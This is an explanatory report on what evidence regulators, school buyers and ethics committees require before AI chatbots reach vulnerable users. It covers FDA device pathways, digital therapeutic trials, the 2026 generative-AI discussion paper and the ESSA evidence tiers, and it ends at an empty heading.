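# How much evidence should come before AI chatbots are deployed with vulnerable people

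## The tools, the people and those who decide

An AI chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language, by text or voice. Developers offer chatbots as support to children, disabled people and people in distress, often after little testing with any of those groups. Human help is scarce, while a chatbot is cheap and available at any hour. But a chatbot may give a harmful reply to someone poorly placed to recognise it, and nobody else may find out. Regulators, schools and research ethics committees have to decide how much evidence should come before release, and they ask for different evidence.

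Suppose a school district wants to offer a chatbot that teaches coping skills to its 50,000 pupils aged 13 to 17, some of them disabled. A pupil who feels anxious before an exam types a few lines. The chatbot suggests a way to slow her breathing, or asks what she expects to go wrong and helps her plan for it. The district does not present this as treatment for any illness. Pupils can use it at home as well as in class, usually with no adult reading along. Many teenagers already turn to products like ChatGPT for support, so pupils without the district's chatbot would often use another one.

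### Why the same question gets different answers

These chatbots run on large language models. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing by the US Food and Drug Administration for its outside advisers, describes these as AI models that learn the relationships between words from large collections of text. Given the conversation so far, the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It usually picks at random, favouring words with higher probabilities. If "breathe" has a probability of 60 per cent and "talk" has 25 per cent, most replies will continue with "breathe" but many will continue with "talk", and one different word early on can change the rest of the reply. Developers can adjust how the software picks with a setting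 called temperature. At zero, it always picks the most likely word.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, because the computer systems that run the model do not behave identically every time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation across several chips, models and workloads. It hardly mattered when the model was nearly certain of the next word, but mattered much more when a word had a probability between 20 and 80 per cent.

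How much this changes the answers depends on the model. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) repeatedly put the same multiple-choice questions to small models and got consistent answers only about 50 to 80 per cent of the time, often at low temperatures. The models behind the leading chatbots are far bigger and may well be more consistent. A small change in wording, spelling or even spacing can also alter a reply dramatically, according to *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025). This is a problem for the district because a pupil who is dyslexic or types with a head pointer will not write the tidy sentences that testers write.

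The FDA glossary defines a "locked model" as one that gives the same output every time for the same input and does not change with use. An ordinary chatbot does not fit that description, and its maker may also replace the underlying model with a newer one. One good answer in a sales demonstration is therefore weak evidence of how the chatbot will answer the next pupil, and useful evidence has to come as rates. If one conversation in a thousand goes badly wrong, a demonstration of twenty conversations will very probably not include one. At that rate, if 50,000 pupils have one conversation each, about fifty of those conversations will go badly wrong.

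### What the maker says the product is for

ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot. Its maker sells it for any use, and some people choose to use it for comfort or advice. A support tool, such as the district's chatbot, is a chatbot that someone builds or sells to help a particular group with distress, learning or daily life. It is often a general-purpose model with extra instructions, some filters and a different name, so both kinds of chatbot may use the same model.

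US device law depends more on a product's "intended use" than on its technology. The FDA judges intended use from the product's labels, advertising and design, the seller's statements, and the circumstances of distribution. If a maker knows its product is used for a purpose it does not advertise, that can also be evidence of intent. Software intended to treat a diagnosed condition is a digital therapeutic, and the device rules apply to it. Most mental health apps are offered as wellness products that the agency has neither reviewed nor authorised, and users may not know the difference.

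The district's chatbot falls near the line. FDA gives the example of an app that offers people with diagnosed psychiatric conditions a "skill of the day" for when their anxiety rises. It considers the app a medical device but doesn't enforce the rules for it because the risk is so low. A chatbot that teaches the same skill can also produce sentences that nobody wrote in advance, and the pupil using it may not have a diagnosis.

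### Who counts as vulnerable

In decisions about deploying a chatbot, a user counts as vulnerable if she is more likely than other users to be harmed, less able to notice or report harm, or less free to refuse the tool. A careless reply may hurt a pupil with depression more than it would hurt her classmates, even though she is just as able to complain about it. A pupil with an intellectual disability may mistake bad advice for good advice, or lack the words to tell a parent what happened. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* warns that a breach of confidentiality can harm an adolescent socially, psychologically or physically, which gives a pupil a reason not to report harm.

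A pupil's freedom to refuse is what schools most easily overlook. Even a healthy, confident 17-year-old may find it hard to say no when a teacher hands out the tool in class. Gordon (2020), in *Vulnerability in Research*, uses the term "institutional vulnerability" for people under the formal authority of others, such as prisoners and soldiers, and it fits pupils reasonably well. *An umbrella review of reviews on challenges to meaningful adolescent involvement* found that individuals can feel pressure to take part when a school gives consent as a group.

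The older way of deciding who is vulnerable is by group. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which issues rules on research with people, lists children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and economically or educationally disadvantaged people as examples of those who need extra safeguards (HHS, 2021). This approach is most convincing for children, who differ a good deal in maturity but all lack the fully developed capacity for autonomous decisions, according to a US presidential commission quoted by Gordon. A group rule is also hard to evade, because nobody can get around it by arguing that particular 13-year-olds are unusually sensible.

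Rogers's *Vulnerability*, a history of the idea in research ethics, cites a survey of eleven guidelines that found thirty-two characteristics that supposedly mark a person as vulnerable, including being a woman. Only three of the guidelines defined the word. Lists that long cover almost everyone, and they hide differences within each group. For example, some adolescents under sixteen can weigh complicated information and reach a considered decision and some cannot, but all of them are labelled vulnerable.

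A label can also do harm when it leads researchers to leave people out. Gordon describes benzyl alcohol, a preservative in hospital fluids that had proved safe in adults but that nobody had studied in newborn animals. Premature infants could not break it down properly, and sixteen died. After one intensive care unit stopped using it in flush solutions, mortality among its smallest infants fell from 81 to 46 per cent. Findings about a chatbot may carry over from adults to 13-year-olds much better than that, but researchers still have to check whether they do. However, *Layered vulnerability and researchers’ responsibilities* describes a "vulnerability paradox" in which groups seen as vulnerable need evidence-based help, but the research needed to provide it may deepen the causes of their vulnerability.

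The philosopher Florencia Luna offers a different picture, in which vulnerability comes in layers that a situation can add or take away. In her example, which *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells, a woman is not vulnerable as such. She becomes so in a country that limits women's reproductive rights, and more so if she is also poor and cannot read. Luna (2019), in *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability*, added a guide to ranking the layers, and Palk, Bitta and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, set out how an ethics committee could use it:

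1. Identify all the layers that a study touches.
2. Rank them, putting first those that could do the most harm and are most likely to.
3. Find the trigger, or "stimulus condition", that would turn each dormant layer into actual harm.
4. Look for cascades, where one layer creates others or makes them worse. Palk and colleagues imagine a student with an undiagnosed psychiatric disorder who cannot concentrate, fails, leaves university, gets worse and ends up isolated. Cascades like this move to the top of the ranking.

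The risk a chatbot poses to a 14-year-old in the district who has a language disorder depends on her circumstances as well as her diagnosis. At noon, in a classroom with a counsellor down the corridor, she may be puzzled by a reply and come to no further harm. If she uses the chatbot at midnight after a quarrel with her best friend, she may take a figurative sentence literally and act on it because she has no one to ask.

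Recent work on chatbots points to a similar conclusion. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the risk to a combination of the user's condition, the content of the conversation, the pattern the relationship is taking (such as growing dependence), and the product's setting, including whether it stores past conversations and whether a human oversees it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) offers some experimental support. It tested chatbots on simulated users, which are programs that play people seeking help, and varied both their psychological vulnerability and what they wanted from the conversation. How much a given vulnerability led to worrying replies depended strongly on what the user wanted. But simulated users with no mental health problem, and the same range of aims, got clearly fewer worrying replies. This partly supports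 the use of group labels, since belonging to a vulnerable group did predict risk, if unevenly. How well group membership would predict risk for real teenagers is unclear.

No district can map the layers for 50,000 pupils one at a time, and Palk and colleagues accept that committees will go on referring to groups in some form. A sensible compromise is to use the group label to decide whether to ask for extra evidence, and the layers to decide what to test. The district would then test the chatbot with late-night use, with odd spelling, and with pupils who would struggle to report a bad reply.

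### Who decides

A device regulator, such as the FDA in the United States, decides whether a maker may market a product as a medical device. It looks for a "reasonable assurance" that the product is safe and effective. By November 2025, the FDA had authorised no AI-enabled device for mental health.

A school buyer, typically a district office, decides whether pupils get the product. It usually asks about price, privacy, accessibility and fit with the school day, and may or may not ask for proof that the product works.

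A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, decides whether a study with people may go ahead. The US Department of Health and Human Services requires each board to have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The committee must find that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the knowledge the study is likely to produce. It can suspend a study after unexpected serious harm.

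The district's plan could go ahead without most of these checks. If the maker avoids any medical purpose, the regulator may never look at the product, and if the district hands out the chatbot without studying it, an ethics committee has no research to review. The school buyer would then be the only remaining check.

### How to read a trial

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the product by chance. If they toss a coin for each of 200 pupils to decide who gets a chatbot, the two groups will be similar in age, distress, home life and everything nobody thought to measure, apart from some random differences. If the groups differ later, the chatbot is the likely reason.

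The strength of a trial's evidence depends heavily on what the comparison group gets. A waitlist control group gets nothing during the trial and the product afterwards, so any improvement that comes from attention or hope is counted as an effect of the chatbot. A sham control group gets a similar app without the therapeutic element. People in mental health studies often improve on a placebo, which is why, according to the FDA, trials of these devices typically give the comparison group the same experience as the treatment group in everything except that element.

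The effect size measures how big the difference is. Researchers often divide the gap between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread, so that readers can compare trials that used different questionnaires. If the chatbot group ends up 2 points lower on a distress scale with a standard deviation of 8, the effect size is 2/8, or 0.25, which is small by the usual convention. A small average benefit may still be worth having across 50,000 pupils, though the average can improve even when a few pupils get much worse.

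A confidence interval shows how far chance might have moved the result. For a small effect like this one, with *n* pupils in each group, the 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 × √(2/*n*) either side of the estimate. With 100 pupils in each group, it runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.53, so the trial is compatible with no benefit. With 1,000 in each, it narrows to between 0.16 and 0.34. The "95 per cent" means that over many trials, about 95 in 100 such intervals will contain the true value.

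An adverse event is any harm to a participant or user during use, whether or not the product caused it. A panic attack after a conversation counts, and so does a broken arm. The definition is wide so that the person keeping the record does not have to guess at causes, which researchers can judge better by comparing the groups in a trial. Small trials can still miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one pupil in a thousand, there is about a 90 per cent chance that a trial giving it to 100 pupils will include no such case.

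Some evidence can only come from use. Regulators distinguish premarket evidence, which a maker gathers before selling a product, from postmarket evidence, which is gathered while people are using it. The FDA weighs how much to demand at each point. The district has the same choice on a smaller scale. It could use a staged deployment, starting with a few hundred pupils and expanding in steps, each depending on the results of the one before. It could also set a stopping rule, a result chosen in advance that would halt or reverse the release. With or without these measures, it has to decide what it must know before the first pupil uses the chatbot, and what more it must know before all 50,000 do.

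## What regulators of digital therapeutics require

The FDA reviews evidence before sale for only some mental health software. The maker of a digital therapeutic usually has to run a controlled trial, while a wellness app's maker may not have to submit anything to the agency, even if its product runs on the same model and reaches the same teenagers.

### How the FDA sorts products

The FDA sorts products into three groups by their intended use. Guerrieri (2025) gave an example of each in *FDA Perspective*, a talk to the agency's outside advisers. An app that sends people daily motivational tips to reduce stress is not a medical device. A "skill of the day" app is a device, but the FDA does not review it. The FDA reviews an app that provides computerised behavioural therapy for a psychiatric disorder while a clinician supervises the patient's treatment.

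The federal statute on devices covers products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. It does not cover software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with a disease. A chatbot that "helps pupils cope with exam stress" would therefore normally fall outside the statute, while the same chatbot sold to "treat generalised anxiety disorder" would be covered. For a middle group of products, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce the rules "at this time", so it could start doing so without any change in the law.

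These boundaries are harder to maintain for a chatbot than for older apps. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records public speakers disagreeing about this. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, said the distinction between wellness tools and devices was flawed because vulnerable users may quickly go from mild problems to a crisis. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, which makes a support app called Ash, thought generative AI wellness products could stay low-risk under the existing guidance. His company has an obvious interest in that view. Zuckerman's objection also applies more strongly to chatbots. An app that sends motivational tips sends them whatever the user is going through, but a pupil can write to a chatbot about exam nerves in one message and self-harm in the next, and it will reply to both.

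The FDA reissued its guidance on general wellness products in January 2026. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive later that year that the agency had loosened some limits on which digital tools count as wellness products but had not changed how it regulates AI software that counts as a device. She described most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

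### Routes to market

The FDA assigns each type of device to class I, II or III, with more controls as the risk rises. Most of the lowest-risk devices need no review before sale. Makers of other devices generally take one of three routes to market.

| Route | Which devices | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Low to moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the old one, meaning as safe and effective |
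| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with nothing similar on the market | The proposed controls give reasonable assurance that this new type of device is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is safe and effective in its own right, without reference to an older one |

A De Novo decision creates a new type of device, and later makers can use the first product as their comparison in a 510(k). The 2017 decision on reSET, an app for substance use disorders, created such a type for behavioural therapy. Using an earlier product as the comparison saves later makers work, but a modest first product can set a low standard for those that follow. Zuckerman told the committee that 510(k) review was inappropriate for AI therapy and that the other two routes should require randomised trials.

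The Code of Federal Regulations' *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders* (21 CFR 882.5801) sets the rules for reSET's type of device. It covers prescription products that deliver behavioural therapy for a specific condition in addition to clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. These devices are in class II and are subject to "special controls", which are requirements specific to their type. The maker must provide clinical data that describe a validated model of therapy for the disorder and validate that model as the software delivers it. The maker must also test the software and analyse its hazards. According to FindLaw's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders*, labelling for patients and doctors must warn that the product is not a standalone therapy and does not replace medication, and labelling for doctors must also summarise the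 clinical testing.

A chatbot that treats people who have no therapist does not fit this description. Its maker would have to persuade the FDA to accept a new type of device, probably through De Novo, or seek premarket approval. A chatbot that guides patients through a fixed course of exercises between appointments would be much closer to the existing type.

The FDA has accepted only narrow claims under these rules. Scott (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, lists reSET-O, a version of reSET for opioid use disorder, as a way to keep patients in outpatient treatment. Keeping patients in treatment is useful, but it is a smaller result than curing an addiction. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices.

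### What two products had to show

For products like these, the FDA expects a trial in which researchers choose the outcomes in advance and those outcomes represent a clinically meaningful improvement. The sham control should take as much of the patient's time as the real product, and the trial's length should suit the disorder. Two products for conditions common among pupils and their parents illustrate the evidence the FDA can accept.

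EndeavorRx is a video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which the FDA authorised through De Novo in 2020. In its main trial, STARS-ADHD, researchers randomly assigned 348 children aged 8 to 12 to EndeavorRx or to a word game. The children played at home for about 25 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks. The main outcome, the score on a computerised attention test, rose by 0.93 points with EndeavorRx and 0.03 with the word game. The difference of 0.90 points was about 0.29 standard deviations. A few children got headaches or became frustrated, and none had a serious adverse event.

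Ratings of the children's ADHD symptoms and of their difficulties in daily life improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them. A parent of a child in the trial could have seen a real improvement and wrongly credited the game for it. The FDA nevertheless judged that the benefits outweighed the small risks. The FDA's *Classification of the Digital Therapy Device for Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* (2024) formally placed this type of product in class II, where makers of later products can use it as a comparison.

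Rejoyn, which the FDA cleared through a 510(k) in 2024, is an app for adults with depression who already take antidepressants. It combines short lessons based on cognitive behavioural therapy with a memory exercise that uses pictures of emotional faces. Its trial, Mirai, compared six weeks of Rejoyn with a sham app in 386 adults aged 22 to 64. Depression eased in both groups. The Rejoyn group improved by about two points more on a 60-point scale, and whether that difference was statistically significant depended on which participants the analysts included.

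Regulators can therefore clear a product that has only a small average advantage over a well-designed sham, sometimes on a measure that doesn't closely match what families care about. This is still much stronger evidence than most wellness apps have. Either product would probably have shown a much larger benefit in a trial that compared it with a waitlist.

It would be difficult to copy these trials exactly for a chatbot. Researchers can replace EndeavorRx's attention training with a word game and leave everything else much the same. With a chatbot, the feeling of having someone to talk to may be a large part of the treatment, so a sham that chats warmly about nothing in particular could be partly therapeutic, and participants would be able to tell that one that chats badly is the sham. Pamela Scott told the committee that generative AI raises new questions about control groups and about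 keeping participants from knowing which group they are in. Unlike a generative chatbot, EndeavorRx and Rejoyn did not produce new sentences for each user, so their trials tested the same content that was sold.

### A hypothetical chatbot for depression

In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, whose advice is not binding, to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot built on a large language model. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a patient with major depressive disorder who is sometimes tearful and keeps refusing therapy, but will try software. A doctor prescribes the chatbot, and the patient uses it alone at home. The product is for adults who are not in therapy. The minimum age is 22 because the FDA counts people up to 21 as children or adolescents in its questions about devices.

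Committee members saw benefits in earlier and wider access to therapy, especially in rural areas, but also listed risks, including missed signs of self-harm, invented advice and overuse. They felt that waitlist controls might not be ideal for evidence gathered before a product is sold, and wanted a stronger comparison. Dr Torous, a committee member, raised the same problem with Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which reviews digital health products for insurers and employers. Many of the studies in the institute's review had waitlist or inactive controls. Pearson accepted the point and offered to share results separated by type of control group.

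The committee also wanted trials to exclude fewer people and to measure more than scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire. It suggested measuring how well patients function in daily life and how often the chatbot fails to detect a safety problem. Measuring missed problems takes a lot of work because they produce no alert, so somebody has to read conversations that the software didn't flag. Evaluation would proceed in steps, beginning with a clinician overseeing use.

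Speakers disagreed about how restrictive the final rules should be. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the team behind Therabot, a therapy chatbot tested in a randomised trial, warned against rules that tie every product to one diagnosis or to a prescription. Patients often have several conditions, and many already use unregulated chatbots. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. Jacobson is right that strict rules can push people towards unregulated products. This supports testing new chatbots against what people already use, but it does not show that the new ones work.

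The FDA then asked what would change if the maker sold the chatbot over the counter, without a prescription. Members regarded every version of this as much riskier:

- For people who already had a diagnosis of depression, they would consider over-the-counter use only in mild cases. They wanted evidence as strong as for supervised use, a reliable check that the buyer had the diagnosis, a route to human help and long-term safety data.
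- If the chatbot also made the diagnosis, it would have to agree closely with clinicians and rule out other medical and psychiatric causes. The maker would need extensive randomised trials, and the software would have to stop or hand over when it was uncertain.
- A chatbot that diagnosed and treated several conditions related to sadness would face the highest bar of all, since each added condition gives it more ways to miss something.

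The committee set stricter requirements for children and adolescents, even for prescription use. It wanted large, well-controlled trials run by specialists, with child psychiatrists helping to develop and evaluate the product. It said developers should design for each age group and might need to change how the product works as a child grows up. It also said clinicians should supervise continuously and receive data from the device. Members recognised that a chatbot might give coping tools to a teenager who fears the stigma of therapy or whose parents oppose it, but expressed "strong discomfort" with over-the-counter or autonomous use.

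Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen wanted to keep autonomous AI therapy from children until it had proved safe and effective in adults. Running trials with adults first is sensible because they can usually report harm more easily, but these trials cannot replace trials with children, which the committee also wanted.

The district's plan is uncomfortably close to what the committee liked least, because minors would use a chatbot alone at night and no clinician would receive any data. The plan falls outside the committee's discussion only because nobody calls it treatment.

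### The August 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that describes a broader scheme for every medical device that uses generative AI. The paper is neither guidance nor draft guidance, and the FDA says it does not communicate what evidence the agency expects in future applications. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to carry out the scheme.

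The scheme begins with a grid for judging risk. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains the two axes. One is how far the software acts on its own, and it has four levels:

1. It gives information without pointing to any action, such as a score for the risk of a future heart problem.
2. It gives information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
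3. It acts under the supervision of a health professional.
4. It acts entirely on its own.

The other axis is how bad the consequences could be if someone relies on a wrong answer. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with the same supervision. Information alone can also rank high. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a firm that helps companies through FDA review, gives the FDA paper's example of advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain.

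A single chatbot conversation can cover several positions on the grid. Suppose a pupil asks how to calm down before an exam, then mentions she has taken some tablets. "Try breathing out slowly" is a harmless answer to her question, but it could be disastrous as a reply to her second message. The FDA is therefore considering judging risk over realistic conversations. It also doubts that adding "talk to your doctor" makes advice less directive. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that products for patients may need tighter controls because patients are less able than clinicians to spot a mistake.

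The next part of the scheme is modelled on how doctors qualify. Testing ordinary software means trying a representative sample of inputs and checking the outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA suspects generative products have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical. Medical schools similarly cannot test a student on every patient she will meet, so they examine her knowledge and then watch her practise.

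For software, the exam would be "benchmarking", a large set of tests without patients. The ten areas that Innolitics lists include how quickly the product recognises an emergency as a conversation develops, whether it stays within its purpose when a user tries to manipulate it, and whether it indicates when an answer is uncertain. Testers would also repeat and reword questions, and compare results across dialects and levels of literacy. A product that sent every user to hospital would also fail. Testers would use the finished product, with its instructions and filters, because good results for the underlying model do not establish that a product built on it is safe.

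"Clinical confirmation" would follow, and the paper offers five methods in rising order of rigour:

1. Run the product on inputs that real patients have already written.
2. Let it run alongside ordinary care, recording its answers without showing them to anyone involved in that care. The FDA calls this shadow deployment.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge how it handles real cases.
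5. Run a prospective study with patients, which may be a randomised trial.

Not every product would have to reach the last step, and the early methods suit some products better than others. In shadow deployment, a pupil would write to a human counsellor while the chatbot composed replies without sending them. Because the pupil's next message would answer the counsellor, the test could assess the chatbot's individual replies but not where a whole conversation with it would have led. Actors can follow a conversation to its end, but testing with them can't show whether the chatbot reduces depression. A controlled study is therefore hard to avoid for a support tool that claims to reduce distress.

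The most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and checking for a decline in performance. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version in one population and can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Abrams, by contrast, had complained to the advisory committee that the FDA too often approves first and evaluates problems later. He wanted makers to deal with changes in performance before authorisation.

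Monitoring is necessary to catch the rare harms that small trials miss, but it is a poor substitute for a trial in showing benefit. Depressed people often improve without treatment, as they did in Rejoyn's sham group, and ordinary monitoring has no comparison group to show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. If the FDA accepts monitoring in place of some trial evidence, it would make more sense to be flexible about uncommon risks than about whether the product helps at all. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the agency will go far, because earlier guidance already allowed later data to settle some questions about effectiveness and the agency's device centre has been reluctant to use that freedom.

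Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has also not explained which functions count as devices, what evidence each part of the grid would call for, or how the grid relates to classes I, II and III. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. The comment period closed on 19 October, and Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) counted hundreds of comments. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and Covington notes that the key guidance took years to follow.

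### When the model changes

A maker that updates an authorised device may have to apply to the FDA again. Software that changes every few months could always have an application pending, so the agency lets makers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one.

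Guerrieri described the plan's three parts to the committee. The maker first specifies the changes it plans to make and the performance it expects afterwards. It then sets out how it will develop, test and introduce the changes. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. For a coping-skills chatbot, the maker might plan to add sleep exercises, rerun every crisis test, and release the new version only if it misses no more emergencies than the old one.

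This works best for changes that the maker can foresee. A chatbot's maker often rents its model from another company, which may replace it with one that behaves differently in ways nobody has yet discovered. A plan to install whatever model comes next would hardly count as describing a specific modification. Guerrieri asked the committee how specific a plan could be given the nature of the technology, and what limits it should place on automatic updates. The 2026 paper raises the question of how makers can detect and respond to changes in a model they do not control, whether by contract or by technical means. It also suggests a voluntary file in which the model's developer could confidentially give the FDA information about the model, including promises to announce updates. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and a school district could reasonably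 ask for the same.

### What has authorisation now

No chatbot had FDA authorisation for mental health care as of November 2026, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Two companies advertise that their chatbots have an FDA designation for faster review, but GAO warns that the designation does not guarantee authorisation. The FDA has admitted some generative AI products, including a voice agent for cognitive behavioural therapy, to a pilot that lets companies gather real-world data without premarket authorisation.

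Outside mental health, there is some disagreement about whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had not. Innolitics cites an UpDoc product that the agency cleared in December 2025, which it describes as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. The disagreement may be partly about what to call a generative AI device. UpDoc's design is interesting because a language model talks to the patient, while rules that somebody wrote and checked determine the treatment.

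The FDA continues to clear more conventional software. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, reports that in July 2026 the agency cleared Motivista, a prescription product without a conversational AI, for certain symptoms of schizophrenia. Guidance on evidence for digital mental health treatments is further off. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes it only on a list headed "under construction", below the agency's priorities for the year.

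### Britain and the US states

In Britain the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also starts from what the maker intends the product to do. Under its 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology, whether software counts as a medical device depends first on whether it has a medical purpose, such as treating or monitoring a mental health condition, and then on how much it does. A page of static advice is unlikely to be a device, while a program that tailors therapy to a patient's answers probably is. Every device needs a clinical evaluation, but how it is checked depends on its class. Makers of devices in the lowest class generally declare for themselves that the product meets the rules, while an independent "approved body" examines devices in higher classes. A medical device can therefore be lawful in Britain even if no outsider has assessed its effectiveness,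 so a school should ask the maker for the device's class and clinical evaluation.

American states have moved faster than the FDA, and in a different direction. State legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). Earlier laws in Illinois and Nevada show the two main approaches. Illinois in 2025 barred companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, and barred therapists from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients. Nevada prohibited makers from presenting AI as able to provide mental health care. It also barred public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker, which could rule out the district's chatbot there, depending on how closely its lessons resembled counselling.

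New York and California regulate companion chatbots, which people use for something like friendship. Both states require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. California also requires protections for users the operator knows are minors.

Neither approach depends on evidence of benefit. The Illinois ban makes no exception for a chatbot with an excellent randomised trial, and California allows companion chatbots with no trial if they have the required protocol and disclosures. These laws may prevent some serious harm, and they cover products that the FDA does not review, but they give makers little reason to find out whether their chatbots help anyone. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst for Congress, found that much of what is known about people's interactions with AI chatbots comes from short studies or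 from the companies themselves, and suggested that Congress could pay for longer studies.

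## What schools ask for before they buy

A school district can buy a chatbot that no medical regulator has reviewed. US education law defines what counts as evidence that a product works, but the definition applies to only some of the money districts spend. Most checks before a purchase concern pupils' data, access for disabled pupils, security and price.

### Four tiers of evidence

The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 (ESSA), the main federal law on school funding, sorts evidence into four tiers. The top three require at least one study showing a statistically significant improvement in a relevant outcome, and the fourth requires a good reason to expect such an improvement. IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, publishes the statutory definition.

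| Tier | What it requires | What it could mean for the district's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1, strong | A well-run experiment, normally a randomised trial | Chance decides which pupils get the chatbot |
| 2, moderate | A well-run quasi-experiment, in which something other than chance decides who gets the product | Researchers compare schools that bought it with similar schools that did not |
| 3, promising | A correlational study with statistical controls for selection bias | Frequent users are less distressed than other pupils, after allowing for how distressed they were before |
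| 4, rationale | A research-based account of why the product should work, and some effort to study its effects | The maker cites research on breathing exercises and plans a study |

For a support tool, the third tier is much weaker than the second. Pupils who keep talking to a chatbot may be more motivated or lonelier than their classmates, and researchers can adjust only for measured differences.

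For the top two tiers, the Kentucky Department of Education also lists a minimum of 350 participants in more than one school or district. A trial of that size could still easily miss a rare but serious harm. *Every Student Succeeds Act Evidence Requirements Across Federal Programs* (2019), a summary by the American Institutes for Research, adds that other causal studies must not show overriding negative effects, which helps only if somebody has looked for such effects.

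Schools that ask for just one positive study also risk being misled by luck. Suppose a maker tests a useless product on ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5 per cent chance of a significant result in the product's favour. The chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 per cent, unless reviewers correct for the number of tests.

ESSA's evidence tiers apply to only part of school spending. The California Department of Education says that school improvement money under Section 1003, which goes to struggling schools, must pay for something in the top three tiers. Other programmes under Titles I to IV can rely on the fourth. Some programmes only encourage schools to use evidence, according to the State of North Dakota's *Evidence-Based Interventions Under the ESSA*. Federal money is also only around a tenth of US school funding. A district does not have to meet any ESSA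 tier if it pays for a chatbot from state or local funds, adopts a free one, or gets one as a new feature in software it already owns.

Where the fourth tier applies, almost any competent maker of a coping-skills chatbot could satisfy it. The U.S. Department of Education's *Tier 4* explains how to use the tier for educational technology. The tier is a sensible start for a new product, because it requires someone to start finding out whether the product works. But the definition sets no deadline for the answer, so a product could stay on that tier for years.

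### What the contract covers

A US school district's lawyers will usually start with privacy. Federal law limits how a district can share pupils' education records with a supplier, and a separate law covers data that online services collect from children under 13. Disability law requires the district to give disabled pupils equal access. The district's technology staff will ask how the supplier encrypts data and who can log in, and its finance office will compare prices.

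These checks matter more for a chatbot than for most school software, because a pupil may type things she has told nobody else. They still leave out much of what could go wrong. An accessibility review can show that a blind pupil's screen reader reads the chatbot's replies aloud, but not that a pupil with a language disorder understands them.

New York City has a fairly developed system for vetting suppliers, dating from 2023. In the spring of 2026 it still had no guidelines for reviewing an AI product's bias or instructional effectiveness, Brooklyn Eagle reported (Walsh, 2026). The city expected to add them in June, but put its AI guidance on hold after parents protested. The vetting covers both free and paid tools, according to a correction to the same story.

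Few buyers seem to ask for strong evidence unprompted. UNESCO's 2023 Global Education Monitoring Report cites a survey in 17 US states in which only 11 per cent of teachers and administrators asked for peer-reviewed evidence before adopting a product. It also reports that 7 per cent of education technology companies in the United Kingdom had run a randomised trial. Both figures date from before schools bought much generative AI, so habits may have changed.

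### England's product standards

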